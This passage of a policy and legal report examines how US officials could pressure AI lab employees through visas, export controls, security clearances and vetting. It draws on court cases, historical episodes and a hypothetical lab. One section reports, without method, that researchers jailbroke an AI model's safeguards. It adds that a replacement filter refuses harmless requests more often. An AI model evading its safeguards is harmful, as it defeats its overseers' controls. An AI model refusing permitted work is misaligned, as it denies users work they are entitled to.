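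Foreign employees still depend on officials at the final stage, after they have applied for a green card. Many applicants work on separate permits while they wait. In December 2025, DHS cut the maximum length of some work permits from five years to 18 months, according to Faegre Drinker (2026), so their holders must now apply for renewal more than three times as often.

### Which of these decisions a court will review

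Courts can generally review the denial of an H-1B petition, although the employer is usually the one who has to sue. The immigrant petition for her green card has less protection. In *Bouarfa v. Mayorkas* (2024), the Supreme Court unanimously held that courts cannot review a decision to revoke an approved immigrant petition. Congress had allowed the secretary of homeland security to revoke petitions "at any time" for what he "deems to be good and sufficient cause", and the justices read this as a grant of discretion. The case concerned a marriage-based petition, but the same statute governs employers' petitions. The Court noted that the petitioner could file again and challenge a denial. But if the revocation was for fraud or a serious error, someone who has waited nine years can also lose her place in the queue.

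Consular officers have even more freedom. Sandra Muñoz, an American citizen, sued after an officer refused her Salvadoran husband a visa and at first cited only a broad provision on unlawful activity. In *Department of State v. Muñoz* (2024), the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that a citizen has no constitutional right to have her noncitizen spouse admitted, and reaffirmed that courts generally do not review consular refusals. A narrow exception applies when a refusal burdens an American's own constitutional rights. Larkfield's American staff might argue that they had a right to hear from their colleague, but even then the officer would need to give only a reason that looks legitimate on its face.

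The statute also bars courts from reviewing visa revocations, except in a deportation case where the revocation is the only ground. Even in a deportation case, it may be hard to prove that officials used immigration status as leverage. In *Reno v. American-Arab Anti-Discrimination Committee* (1999), the Supreme Court held that people in the country unlawfully generally cannot defend themselves by showing that officials singled them out, though it left room for a rare and outrageous case. The hypothetical engineer whose file shows an unreported change of workplace might therefore never get a judge to consider how officials treated the same error at other companies.

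| Status | What officials can do to her | Who can review it |
|---|---|---|
| Abroad, waiting for a visa | Refuse the visa | Almost nobody outside the State Department |
| H-1B worker in the country | Deny an extension, revoke her visa, suspend her employer's labor certifications | A court for a denied petition; an immigration judge if the government tries to deport her |
| Permanent resident | Seek deportation on a ground listed in the statute | An immigration judge, then an appeals board and a federal appeals court |
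| Naturalized citizen | Sue to cancel her citizenship for fraud or illegality in obtaining it | A federal district court, before she loses it |
| Citizen by birth | None of these | – |

Citizens by birth are the least exposed. Among noncitizens, permanent residents are by far the safest, because they can change employers freely and the government normally has to prove a case before deporting them. Even so, in March 2025 immigration agents arrested Mahmoud Khalil, a permanent resident who had helped lead pro-Palestinian protests at Columbia University, and held him for more than three months. To seek his deportation, Secretary of State Marco Rubio relied on a provision covering noncitizens whose presence the secretary believes could seriously harm US foreign policy.

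An employee becomes more exposed while she waits for a green card. *L* in the earlier condition grows, because each year adds to what she would lose if she were rejected, and then drops sharply on the day the card arrives. A lab's most senior foreign staff could therefore be its least secure, even if the lab assumes the opposite.

### The export-control letter of June 2026

In June 2026 the government showed that it could cut off a lab's foreign staff without changing anyone's visa. On June 9, Anthropic had released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. It released Fable to the general public with strong safeguards and gave the less restricted Mythos to a small group of trusted partners for defensive work on software security.

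Researchers at Amazon, a large investor in Anthropic, then found a "jailbreak", a way around some of Fable's safeguards. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it to White House officials on June 11 during a call about something else, and that they referred him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. The next day the administration gave Anthropic 90 minutes to fix the weakness or withdraw the models.

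At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. It required the company to get a license before exporting or transferring either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located" (News Times, 2026, reprinting a Bloomberg report). Lutnick warned of civil and criminal penalties. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, and Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) confirms that it also covered the company's own foreign employees.

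Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it could obey the order only by cutting off Americans too. It took both models offline for all customers by 10 p.m. Anthropic could establish its employees' nationality more easily from its own records. The order barred foreign staff from both models but not their American colleagues. Nearly a week later, many employees still had little idea why officials had acted, according to NDTV's *"What To Believe?" US Order On AI Models Leaves Anthropic Workers Confused*, which relays reporting by the New York Times.

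Lutnick had not explained in the letter why the restriction was necessary. He cited a statute that permits interim controls on emerging technology, and a regulation about exports that could end up with the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. The law firm Mayer Brown, in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), found no precedent for using those grounds against all foreigners worldwide. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), gave the official reason in July, when he testified to a House committee. According to S&P Global (2026), he said the order rested on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model" and not on a phone call. He also confirmed that no other department had reviewed it.

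More than 100 outside experts doubted that the jailbreak justified the order and asked the government to lift it, according to ABC News' *Trump administration urged to ease restrictions on Anthropic AI models* (2026). They argued that Mythos was not uniquely good at finding and exploiting flaws. Anthropic later tested eight other models, including some of its own smaller and older ones, and all eight could produce the single exploit that Amazon's researchers had got from Fable.

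Officials had a better reason to worry about foreign access in particular. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that Anthropic had added about 50 organizations to the list of those with access to Mythos after the government approved an earlier version. One was a South Korean telecommunications firm that officials suspected of links to China. A source close to Anthropic told Herrera and Nolan that the company had quickly cut off a telecommunications firm when the government asked. The National Security Agency was pressing for emergency export controls even before Fable's release. But suspicion about one customer is weak grounds for cutting off other foreign nationals, such as a Canadian engineer in San Francisco.

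Lutnick lifted the controls in two steps. On June 26 he wrote that Anthropic had made "significant progress" and had committed to work with the government on standards and releases, so he let its foreign employees and a list of approved organizations use Mythos again without a license. He kept the restrictions on Fable and reserved the right to change his mind, as Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports. In a June 30 letter he withdrew the license requirement for both models, including for foreign staff, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). The foreign employees went without lawful access to Mythos for two weeks and to Fable for 18 days.

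During the talks, Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99 percent of cases but also refuses harmless requests more often. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company also promised the government expanded early access to powerful new models, faster reports of jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research.

None of this looks like an attempt to make an employee break a safety commitment. The order targeted two models, no one is known to have lost a visa over it, and the safeguards ended up stricter. The episode matters because it showed officials what they could do. Lutnick's single letter affected every foreign employee of the company at once, a clear case of shared exposure, and restoring their access became one of the things he could grant as talks progressed. S&P Global reports that Kessler told the House committee his bureau has "tools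 at our disposal" to restrict a lab's models if the lab skips the administration's voluntary review. A later official could use the same tools to demand fewer safeguards.

### Deemed exports and technology control plans

The deemed export rule allowed Lutnick to treat sharing controlled technology with a foreign employee in San Francisco as an export. When a company releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States, US law treats the release as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. If an engineer from Shanghai opens a controlled design file in California, for example, that counts as an export to China by her employer. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that permanent residents do not count as foreign persons, which is one more reason a green card protects a lab employee so well.

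Whether using a model counts as a release is much less clear, because users see its answers but never its weights or code. BIS has told companies since 2009 that remote access to software in the cloud is not an export, as Mayer Brown points out. A bill in Congress would give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that it lacks that power now. The department's best argument is probably that using a model allows distillation, in which someone sends it a huge number of questions and trains a rival on the answers. Harvard Law Review doubts that this is enough, because the regulations exempt a program's machine-readable form from the deemed-export rule even though engineers can work backward from it to the source code. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) is more favorable to the government, calling its authority plausible and the facts murky.

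The objection protects customers better than it protects key persons. An engineer who works directly with the weights handles the technology itself, and even Harvard Law Review says that giving her access is probably a release. So a future order that covered only foreign staff with access to weights would be easier to defend in court than the June letter, and it would apply to exactly the people at Larkfield who can break the red line by copying a file. Before June, some officials suggested a broader measure, barring foreign employees of US labs from frontier models altogether, but industry objections kept it out of an executive order, according to a report in The Information cited by Just Security.

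Defense contractors, chipmakers and universities have handled deemed exports for decades. They rely on technology control plans, which are written procedures for who may see controlled technology and on what terms. BIS expects these plans to include management commitment, physical and information security, personnel screening, training and regular self-evaluation. Just Security recommends adapting them for AI labs. An ordinary firm can log who opened which file, but an AI model can generate controlled information on request, so a lab would have to log prompts and outputs. Most staff would need only a basic check of their status and names. People who query unreleased models or test for cyber or biological risk would answer questions about their foreign contacts, and the few who can move weights or disable safeguards would face the closest scrutiny. A presidential memorandum signed a week before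 the June letter offers government help with such vetting.

Some employees would still need a license. Each application covers one person and includes a résumé, and the employee must stay away from the controlled work until officials decide. Exceptions let citizens of partner countries work with some technology without a license, but Chinese citizens have no comparable exception. Of the researchers who published at NeurIPS 2024 and other leading AI conferences, 38 percent had an undergraduate degree from a Chinese university, so the hardest cases are common. Under the separate rules for arms exports, the policy is to deny licenses for Chinese citizens.

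The security case for these plans is sound, because China actively recruits AI researchers and labs cannot recall a stolen copy of a model's weights. A plan would also help a lab under pressure. If the lab already knew who had access to what, it could offer officials a narrow restriction instead of a ban on all its foreign staff. But the plan works by recording which foreign employees have the most sensitive access. That record is close to the list of key persons an official would want, so labs should protect it as carefully as the weights.

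A lab could remove the shared exposure to visa rules by giving the sensitive jobs only to citizens, but it would lose a large part of the talent pool. This could also be illegal, since US law generally forbids employers to reject refugees and many permanent residents because they are not citizens. The state can still pressure citizens by revoking a clearance or prosecuting them.

### What Anthropic told investors

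Anthropic warned investors about its employees' visas in its S-1, which it filed four months after the June letter and 18 days after the suspension of Microsoft and the others. *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes the company's fear of "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action" over its position on AI safety. Anthropic wrote that particular government bodies might target it "disproportionately or selectively", and listed "targeted immigration or visa actions" alongside investigations and licensing restrictions.

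Elsewhere in the filing, Anthropic warned that stricter immigration policy in general could make it harder to recruit and keep skilled people. Every technology company that hires abroad has that problem, and it isn't a form of leverage. The remark about targeted action is unusual because it ties staff visas to the firm's public positions. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Flags Visa Risks Tied to Its AI Policy Advocacy* (2026), the filing identifies no visa action that has taken place and gives no number of employees who might be affected.

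### Visa measures against speech and research

Outside the labs, the government has already used immigration powers against people for what they said or studied. The American Association of University Professors (AAUP) and the Middle East Studies Association sued after the arrests of Khalil and other noncitizens in the spring of 2025. At trial in *AAUP v. Rubio*, a Homeland Security official testified that his team had reviewed more than 5,000 names, most of them from an anonymous website that lists critics of Israel. Judge William Young ruled on September 30, 2025, that officials had deliberately chilled the speech of noncitizen academics, and that noncitizens lawfully in the country have the same free-speech rights as citizens.

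Under the remedy Young set out in January 2026, if the government changes the immigration status of someone who belonged to either association while the case was under way, a court must presume retaliation and officials must prove a proper reason. This partly helps an engineer who cannot see the agency's files, because the agency now has the burden of producing them. But the remedy covers only members of the two associations who meet certain conditions, and the government could still appeal when Young entered judgment. A lab employee outside those groups could cite his reasoning but could not claim the presumption.

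A second policy targets work closer to what labs do. In May 2025 Rubio announced visa restrictions on foreigners whom the government considers responsible for "censoring" Americans online. That December the State Department told consular officers to check H-1B applicants for past work in fact-checking, content moderation or online safety. The same month it took action against five Europeans, including Imran Ahmed, a permanent resident who runs the Center for Countering Digital Hate. A federal judge temporarily barred officials from detaining him.

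The government has a legitimate interest in resisting foreign officials who try to control what Americans may say, but the policy's reach beyond those officials is a problem. In March 2026 the Coalition for Independent Technology Research, whose members study technology platforms, sued in Washington, D.C. Its director, Brandi Geurkink, writes in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *The U.S. is targeting researchers* that the government then released a memo defending the policy. The memo lists foreign regulations that the administration regards as censorship, but she says it leaves unclear who counts as complicit in them. She adds that some AI researchers now worry about publishing work on surveillance technology in autonomous military systems. Geurkink is a party to the case and describes fear more than enforcement, but fear alone can deter researchers from publishing, and surveillance and autonomous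 weapons are the subjects of Anthropic's two red lines. As of May 2026 the judge had heard arguments on a preliminary injunction but had not ruled.

### Qian Xuesen

Officials who pressure a foreign scientist can also seriously harm their own government. Qian Xuesen came to the United States from China in 1935, became one of the country's leading rocket scientists and helped found the Jet Propulsion Laboratory. He advised the American military during the Second World War and applied for citizenship in 1949. In June 1950 the government withdrew his security clearance because the FBI believed he had belonged to the Communist Party in the 1930s, which he denied.

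He could not do much of his work without a clearance, so he decided to go back to China. Officials stopped him and seized his luggage, which they suspected of containing secret papers, and in September immigration agents held him for about two weeks. The government then ordered his deportation as a former communist, but also forbade him to leave because of what he knew. He spent most of the next five years under surveillance in the Los Angeles area, teaching at Caltech, while officials waited for his knowledge to go out of date. They let him sail in September 1955, after talks with Beijing about Americans held in China.

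Qian went on to lead China's missile program. China tested a missile with a live nuclear warhead in 1966 and launched its first satellite in 1970. Dan Kimball, a senior Navy official who had tried to keep Qian in the United States, later called the affair "the stupidest thing this country ever did".

It is hard to say how much difference he made to China's missile program. China would surely have built missiles without him, though perhaps years later, because the Soviet Union gave it missiles and training in the late 1950s and other Chinese scientists came home from abroad. The loss to the United States is clearer. Its government either drove out a loyal expert who had asked to become a citizen or, if the allegation was true, delivered a communist with two decades of American training to a hostile state.

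Just Security makes a similar argument about AI researchers today, for whom China is the main alternative to the United States. It is a good argument to make to a government, but a lab shouldn't rely on it for protection. The harm from losing Qian came years later and fell on the whole country, while the officials who took away his clearance in 1950 had good reason to fear being blamed for leaving a suspected communist in a rocket laboratory.

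## Security clearances and exclusion from a career

Qian Xuesen's troubles began when he lost his security clearance, a government's permission for a named person to see classified information. In the United States, normally only citizens can hold a clearance, so the government can use clearances to pressure many of the lab employees it cannot threaten through a visa. Withdrawing a clearance only stops an employee from doing certain work, without fining or detaining her, but that may be the only work she is trained to do.

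### How officials grant and withdraw a clearance

An engineer can apply for a clearance only if her employer sponsors her for a job that requires one. She fills in a long questionnaire about her foreign contacts, debts, drug use and police record, investigators check her answers, and a trained official called an adjudicator decides. Executive Order 12968 (Federal Register, 1995) sets the basic rules. The adjudicator may approve her only if her access is "clearly consistent" with national security, and must resolve any doubt against her.

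Adjudicators follow the 13 guidelines in SEAD-4, a directive that the director of national intelligence issued as Security Executive Agent (2017) for agencies and their contractors. The guidelines cover subjects such as allegiance, foreign influence, debt, drinking and misuse of computers. Adjudicators are supposed to judge the whole person, including how serious an incident was, how long ago it happened and whether someone could use it to coerce the applicant. Lying on the questionnaire about an old drug habit may hurt an applicant more than the habit itself. A brother in Shanghai can count against her even if she has done nothing wrong, because Chinese officials might use him to put pressure on her. None of the guidelines concerns an employer's refusal of a government contract, but the one on personal conduct is broad enough to give a hostile official wide discretion.

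An agency can suspend someone's clearance while it investigates worrying information about her. She loses access at once, before anyone has decided whether the information is true. Before revoking the clearance, the agency must normally explain its reasons in writing, hand over the documents behind them as far as secrecy allows, and let her reply and appear in person. She can then appeal to a panel of at least three people, two of them from outside the security field. Most contractors' employees outside the intelligence world can also cross-examine witnesses, according to ClearanceJobs, a website for people with clearances.

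The order also lets officials avoid these steps. An agency head can withhold a step by certifying that it would reveal secrets, and nobody can contest the certificate. More simply, an official can decide that the engineer no longer needs the information. That decision is also final and requires no hearing, because nobody has accused her of anything. Someone who wanted to sideline a lab employee quietly would probably do it this way.

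### Why courts seldom review the merits

Thomas Egan worked as a laborer at a Navy base in Washington State that serviced nuclear-armed submarines. In 1983 the Navy denied him a clearance because of convictions for assault and for possessing a gun as a felon, two earlier gun convictions he had not disclosed, and past drinking problems. The base had no nonsensitive job for him, so the Navy fired him. A federal employment tribunal could review the firing, and Egan wanted it to review the clearance decision too.

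In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the U.S. Supreme Court held 5–3 that the Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears federal employees' appeals, could not review the merits of the Navy's decision to deny a worker a security clearance. Justice Harry Blackmun wrote for the majority that no one has a "right" to a clearance. He reasoned that granting one means predicting how a person will behave, perhaps under pressure, and that outsiders without the necessary expertise could not judge how much risk is acceptable. The board could still check whether the job required a clearance and whether the Navy had followed its procedures.

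Blackmun was interpreting an employment statute, and he left Congress free to provide for more review. Fisher (2009, *Judicial Interpretations of Egan*) complained that officials had since used this narrow case to claim almost unchecked presidential power. Some judges have also extended *Egan*. The FBI revoked Jason Lee's clearance after he failed three polygraph tests, then fired him. Lee attributed this to his race, national origin and protected speech. In *Jason Lee v. Merrick Garland* (D.C. Circuit, 2024), Judge Katsas, who later wrote the Anthropic decision, held that *Egan* bars even constitutional claims of this kind.

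After *Lee*, federal judges in Washington, D.C., generally cannot review whether an agency made an individual clearance decision to enforce the rules or to pressure someone, but they can still examine the method the agency used to reach it.

### What changes when a lab takes on classified work

Few lab employees needed a clearance while the labs sold only to businesses and the public. Installing a model on a classified network, adapting it and finding out why it failed all require cleared people. The number of cleared people will probably grow. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), President Trump gave defense and intelligence agencies 120 days to revise their purchasing so that they could quickly bring in the most advanced models from several vendors.

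Suppose Larkfield wins a classified contract, and three of its five filter engineers get clearances to maintain the surveillance filter on the classified network. If one of them loses her clearance, Larkfield can move her to its commercial products. She keeps her salary, so her *L* is small. But she can no longer protect the filter there, which may be all the official wanted. At a company that does only classified work, she would lose her job, as Egan did.

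Her next employer would probably find out. Agencies record clearance decisions in shared databases and normally accept one another's findings. This spares a cleared engineer a new investigation when she changes jobs, but a revocation also carries over. William Greene, an executive at an aircraft engineering company, lost his clearance in 1953 over alleged communist associations. His company let him go, and he could find no other work in aeronautics. He became an architectural draftsman, and his pay fell from $18,000 a year to $4,400. In 1959, six years after he lost his clearance, the Supreme Court ruled for him because neither Congress nor the president had clearly authorized the government to rely on witnesses he could not confront.

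Classified work also exposes a company's leaders to pressure through their clearances. Federal rules require a contractor's most senior manager and the chair of its board to hold clearances as high as the facility's own. If the government revoked the clearance of Larkfield's chief executive, the directors might have to choose between keeping the chief executive and keeping the classified business. They could replace the chief executive, who signs the contracts, without ever discussing the red line.

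The same contract leaves fewer people who could tell outsiders about a breach. Only cleared staff can see what an agency does with a model on a classified network, and they keep that access only while the agency trusts them. No lab has a case on record of a clearance decision against someone who gave unwelcome advice, so the evidence of what such decisions can do to people comes from elsewhere.

### J. Robert Oppenheimer

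Oppenheimer directed the Los Alamos laboratory, which designed the first atomic bombs. After the war he chaired a committee of scientists that advised the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the civilian agency in charge of nuclear weapons. In October 1949 the committee unanimously opposed a crash program to build the hydrogen bomb. Oppenheimer and five other members warned that the bomb could become "a weapon of genocide". Three months later, President Truman ordered the work to go ahead.

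In November 1953 William Borden, a former congressional staff director, wrote to the FBI that Oppenheimer was "more probably than not" a Soviet agent. President Eisenhower cut off Oppenheimer's access to secrets. On December 21 Lewis Strauss, the AEC's chairman and an opponent of Oppenheimer's in the hydrogen bomb debate, told him he could resign as a consultant or face charges, and Oppenheimer refused to resign.

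The AEC's general manager, Kenneth Nichols, set out the charges in a letter. Most concerned Oppenheimer's communist friends and relatives, or lies he had told in 1943 about a conversation with a friend, Haakon Chevalier. Chevalier had mentioned a man who could pass technical information to the Soviets. Oppenheimer refused but waited months to report it, and then invented details that hid Chevalier's part. The final charge was that he had opposed the hydrogen bomb on moral, technical and political grounds, even after Truman's decision, and had discouraged other scientists from working on it.

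A three-member board heard about 40 witnesses in April and May 1954. The published transcript runs to almost 1,000 pages. The board spent a week before the hearing reading Oppenheimer's FBI files, which his lawyers never saw. His lead lawyer had no clearance and had to leave the room whenever classified matters came up. Oppenheimer admitted under questioning that he had told security officers "a cock-and-bull story" in 1943. Vannevar Bush, who had run the government's wartime research, told the board that Nichols's letter could be read as putting a man on trial for his opinions.

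On May 27 the board voted 2–1 against restoring Oppenheimer's clearance. The majority found him loyal and unusually discreet with secrets, but called his conduct over the hydrogen bomb "sufficiently disturbing" to raise doubts about using him again. Ward Evans, a chemist, dissented, pointing out that the AEC had known most of the damaging facts when it cleared Oppenheimer in 1947.

The AEC's commissioners voted 4–1 against Oppenheimer on June 29. The majority said it had not relied on his views about the hydrogen bomb. It cited "fundamental defects" in his character, chiefly his lies, and his continued association with communists. Henry Smyth, the only scientist among the commissioners, dissented because he found no evidence that Oppenheimer had ever revealed a secret.

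Oppenheimer's clearance would have expired with his consulting contract the next day. The physicist Isidor Rabi had told the board that suspending it was unnecessary: "if you don't want to consult the guy, you don't consult him, period."

Strauss had a case for reopening the 1947 decision to clear Oppenheimer, because Oppenheimer had lied to security officers during a war and Eisenhower had tightened the clearance rules in April 1953. Oppenheimer could also have left quietly. But if the AEC was worried only about his access to secrets, it could have waited a day for his clearance to expire. The public finding that he was unfit also ended his influence over nuclear policy, and the main change since 1947 was his advice on the hydrogen bomb. The government no longer consulted him, but he kept his job as director of the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton.

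Hundreds of scientists at Los Alamos signed a protest. It is harder to establish whether others became less candid, because a junior physicist who softened a memo after reading the transcript would have left no record of doing so. Rabi and Hans Bethe, who had both testified for Oppenheimer, kept advising the government and served on the science committee that Eisenhower brought into the White House in 1957, but they were eminent enough to take the risk.

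On December 16, 2022, 55 years after Oppenheimer's death, Energy Secretary Jennifer Granholm vacated the 1954 decision. Her department had inherited the AEC's weapons work. She found that the AEC had broken its own rules and that evidence of the proceeding's bias had grown over the years. The FBI, for example, had listened in on Oppenheimer's conversations with his lawyers and passed what it learned to Strauss. Granholm did not decide whether Oppenheimer should have been cleared.

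### Linus Pauling's passport

The government can also shut out a scientist who has no clearance to lose. In 1952 the Royal Society invited Linus Pauling, a Caltech chemist and prominent peace campaigner, to a meeting on proteins in London. The State Department refused him a passport, saying the trip would not be in the country's best interests. It gave him a limited passport that summer, after scientists protested, but refused him again for a later trip to India. It relented in 1954, when he won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry and needed to travel to Stockholm.

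It is doubtful that the first refusal kept Pauling from discovering DNA's structure. In the popular story, he would have seen Rosalind Franklin's X-ray photographs in London, but his colleague Robert Corey did see some of them that spring, and Pauling himself visited England a few months later without going to her laboratory. He certainly lost the freedom to accept an invitation without first asking an official who disliked his politics.

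American scientists now have more protection against passport denials. In *Kent v. Dulles* (1958), the Supreme Court held that Congress had not authorized the secretary of state to refuse passports because of people's beliefs or associations. The Court later let the government revoke the passport of a former CIA officer who was exposing agents abroad, but passport holders still have much stronger protection than *Egan* left to clearance holders.

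### Chris Krebs and SentinelOne

Chris Krebs ran the federal government's cybersecurity agency until November 2020, when Trump fired him for vouching for the security of the election Trump had just lost. On April 9, 2025, Trump signed a memorandum revoking Krebs's clearance and ordering a review of his work in government. The memorandum also suspended the clearances of people at organizations associated with him, including his employer, the cybersecurity company SentinelOne.

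SentinelOne announced the next day that it would cooperate. It said fewer than ten of its employees held clearances and it expected no material effect on its business. It did not sue the government or publicly defend Krebs. He resigned a week after the memorandum, telling colleagues that the fight was his, not the company's. Reuters asked 33 cybersecurity companies and three industry groups for comment, and only one commented.

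Suspending the clearances of Krebs's colleagues was plainly leverage. The government did it because of where they worked and what one colleague had said more than four years earlier. It was also a case of shared exposure, since one memorandum affected all of them. No official is known to have asked SentinelOne to let Krebs go, and none needed to, because he could see how his presence might harm the others. SentinelOne suffered little harm because it had so few cleared staff. At a lab with hundreds of cleared staff and a large classified contract, an outspoken employee would feel far more pressure to leave.

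### The law firms and Mark Zaid

Trump treated several large law firms similarly that spring, after they represented his opponents or employed lawyers who had investigated him. His orders suspended their lawyers' clearances, restricted their access to federal buildings and officials, and required government contractors to disclose whether they had hired the firms, according to the Washington Examiner's *Court allows DOJ to proceed with appeal over law firm executive orders*.

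Paul Weiss settled within a week. It promised $40 million of free legal work for causes the president supported, and he withdrew his order against the firm. Eight other firms reached agreements before he had issued orders against them, bringing the total promised to $940 million. Perkins Coie, Jenner & Block, WilmerHale and Susman Godfrey sued instead, and by June 2025 each had won. In *Susman Godfrey LLP v. Executive Office of the President* (2025), Judge Loren AliKhan of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia noted that every court to rule on such an order had permanently blocked it in full.

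Mark Zaid, a lawyer who represents whistleblowers from the intelligence agencies, needs a security clearance because he cannot advise many of his clients without seeing classified material. In 2019 he represented the whistleblower whose complaint led to Trump's first impeachment. In March 2025 Trump ordered agencies to revoke the clearances of a list of people that included Zaid, Joe Biden, Kamala Harris and Hillary Clinton. The director of national intelligence agreed in an interview that the revocations had been "fun". The agencies revoked Zaid's clearance without any of the usual process.

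In December 2025, Judge Amir Ali of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia ordered the government to restore Zaid's clearance in *Zaid v. Executive Office of the President* (2025). Ali accepted that *Egan* and *Lee* stop courts from second-guessing an agency's assessment of a particular person, but no agency had assessed Zaid. Zaid was challenging the government's refusal to assess him, which Ali found was based on Zaid's work for clients who opposed the government. Ali relied on a 1993 appeals decision that distinguishes a clearance decision from the methods used to reach it.

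The government told Ali in January 2026 that it would obey the ruling while it appealed, but it did not rule out intelligence agencies revoking the clearance again for new reasons, as Law360's *Zaid v. Executive Office of the President et al* reports. In March it moved to drop its appeals in the law firms' cases, then changed its mind.

The D.C. Circuit heard the appeals on May 14, 2026. The government's lawyer argued that courts cannot review a president's decision to revoke a clearance, even if the reason was race, religion or a refusal to pay a $1 million bribe, according to Law360's *Mark Zaid v. Executive Office of the President, et al*. Neomi Rao, one of the three judges, who later joined Katsas in the Anthropic decision, questioned whether precedent left the court any room to resolve the clearance dispute. A lawyer quoted in Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Makes Little Headway in Push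 to Revive Trump Law Firm Orders* thought the clearance provisions were among the government's best chances of saving part of the orders. At the time, a ruling was expected within weeks.

| Target | Response | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Paul Weiss | Settled | Trump withdrew the order |
| Eight other firms | Settled in advance | No order |
| Four firms | Sued | Won in the trial courts; the government appealed |
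| Mark Zaid | Sued | Trial court restored his clearance; the government appealed |
| SentinelOne | Cooperated with the review | Krebs resigned |

The firms that sued did better in court than many lawyers had expected, but the orders seem to have changed how other firms behave. In *paul weiss*, a collection of Techdirt posts, Masnick cites reporting that large firms are mostly absent from legal challenges to the administration's policies. He adds that by July 2026 the settlements had themselves become a source of conflict with Trump. Law360's *Boutique Firms Emerge As Trump Admin's 'Achilles' Heel'* reports that smaller firms, which are less afraid of retribution, have taken on many of the cases.

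The victories would help a lab employee less than they seem to. Zaid won because the government had skipped the process and hardly disputed why, so the ruling mostly protects people from officials who act in haste or boast about what they have done. An official who wanted to punish a Larkfield engineer could open an ordinary review, find an unpaid debt or an unreported foreign contact, and let her appeal. A court bound by *Lee* would have great difficulty examining the reasons behind that decision.

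A newer case may test this. On August 7, 2026, the administration revoked the clearance of Frank Kendall, Air Force secretary under Biden. It accused him of disclosing sensitive information about a jet that Qatar had given Trump, according to the Associated Press' *Former Air Force Secretary says he'll sue Trump administration to restore his* (2026). Kendall denies disclosing anything classified, has hired Zaid and says he will sue. Whether or not the accusation is true, it concerns his own conduct, so this revocation looks more like ordinary enforcement than the ones in 2025 did.

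### Government vetting of lab staff

Most lab employees still work without clearances, but the government may soon help vet them. In NSPM-11, Trump told defense and intelligence agencies to develop partnerships with "willing" companies to protect the most advanced AI from theft. These partnerships may include threat intelligence, joint security exercises, better protection for data centers and "assisting with personnel vetting". The vetting help is optional for companies, and the memorandum contains no rules about which employees would be vetted or what would disqualify them.

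Labs have good reason to accept vetting, because they cannot check foreign intelligence files themselves. Constantin (2026), in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*, reports that OpenAI has hired from the CIA and that Anthropic has recruited former intelligence staff to watch for risks among its own employees. In its filing to sell shares, Anthropic wrote that it expects more job applications from people using false identities, and it warned that foreign states or competitors might pressure people it has already hired. Vetting can therefore protect a safety commitment. If an engineer's relatives live under a government that might threaten them, the lab is better off knowing before it gives her access to the weights.

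Vetting gives an employee's own government some of the same power over her that a foreign government might seek. To find what a foreign government could use against her, investigators must ask about her debts, drinking, affairs and family. Her own government then has this information and a say in whether she keeps her job. An official who wanted a lab's surveillance filter switched off would know which engineer was behind on her mortgage.

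NSPM-11 gives some support to this worry. It also directs agencies to ensure that no company can disable, degrade or secretly modify an AI system the military depends on. Agencies must, as far as the law permits, end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against this and the memorandum's other policies, subject to temporary waivers. A lab that enforced a red line with a technical block could count as such a company. Some agencies would both judge the lab's contracts and vet its staff, so a lab that depended on the contracts might not feel free to refuse the vetting.

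Just Security proposes matching vetting to access. For the few people who can move weights or disable safeguards, it recommends adapting the SEAD-4 guidelines, with a detailed questionnaire and continuous checks. At Larkfield, those people would probably be the nine key persons whose access is enough to break the red line. The other 25, and almost everyone else at the company, would keep most of their private lives to themselves. This protects the many employees a government has little reason to press, but it leaves those most useful to press exposed.

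Appeal rights matter more for those nine. NSPM-11 provides none, and its last section states that it creates no enforceable rights. The appeals in Executive Order 12968 cover access to classified information, but most of the lab's weights are not classified. A California law helps a little. An employer that pays an outside firm to investigate an employee's background must tell her what the inquiry covers, get her written permission and let her ask for a copy of the report. But Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, which works against economic espionage, told the Senate Judiciary Committee that a candidate should not see a counterintelligence assessment. Just Security suggests that the government could keep such information and send the lab only a recommendation, and that Congress could override the state's rules for a few sensitive jobs.

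An honest engineer who never sees her file cannot correct a mistake in it, or tell whether the recommendation was made because of her cousin in Tehran or because her employer had just refused a contract. Lyons is right that a spy could learn a lot from her own file, but a lawyer with a clearance could read the engineer's file for her and argue her case before someone outside the agency that wrote it. The government would still have a hold over her, but an official would need a reason he could defend against someone who had read the file.

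The lab should also make the final decision and treat the government's view as advice. If the government recommends against an engineer, the lab can keep her away from the weights and still employ her. The recommendation then harms her less and is less useful to an official who wants her gone. The lab doesn't need to vet every employee whose job is to raise objections. Larkfield's head of safety can read test results and refuse to sign a risk report without access to the weights, so the government has no good reason to investigate her finances, at least for work on commercial products.

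## Criminal investigation and prosecution

An engineer who hides an old drug habit on a clearance questionnaire risks up to five years in prison as well as the loss of the clearance, because deliberately lying on the form is a federal crime. Anyone can face prosecution, including a citizen who has no visa to lose and may never need a clearance. The government needs much stronger evidence to convict someone than to refuse her a visa, but it can do her a great deal of harm before it has to produce that evidence.

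### How an investigation hurts without a conviction

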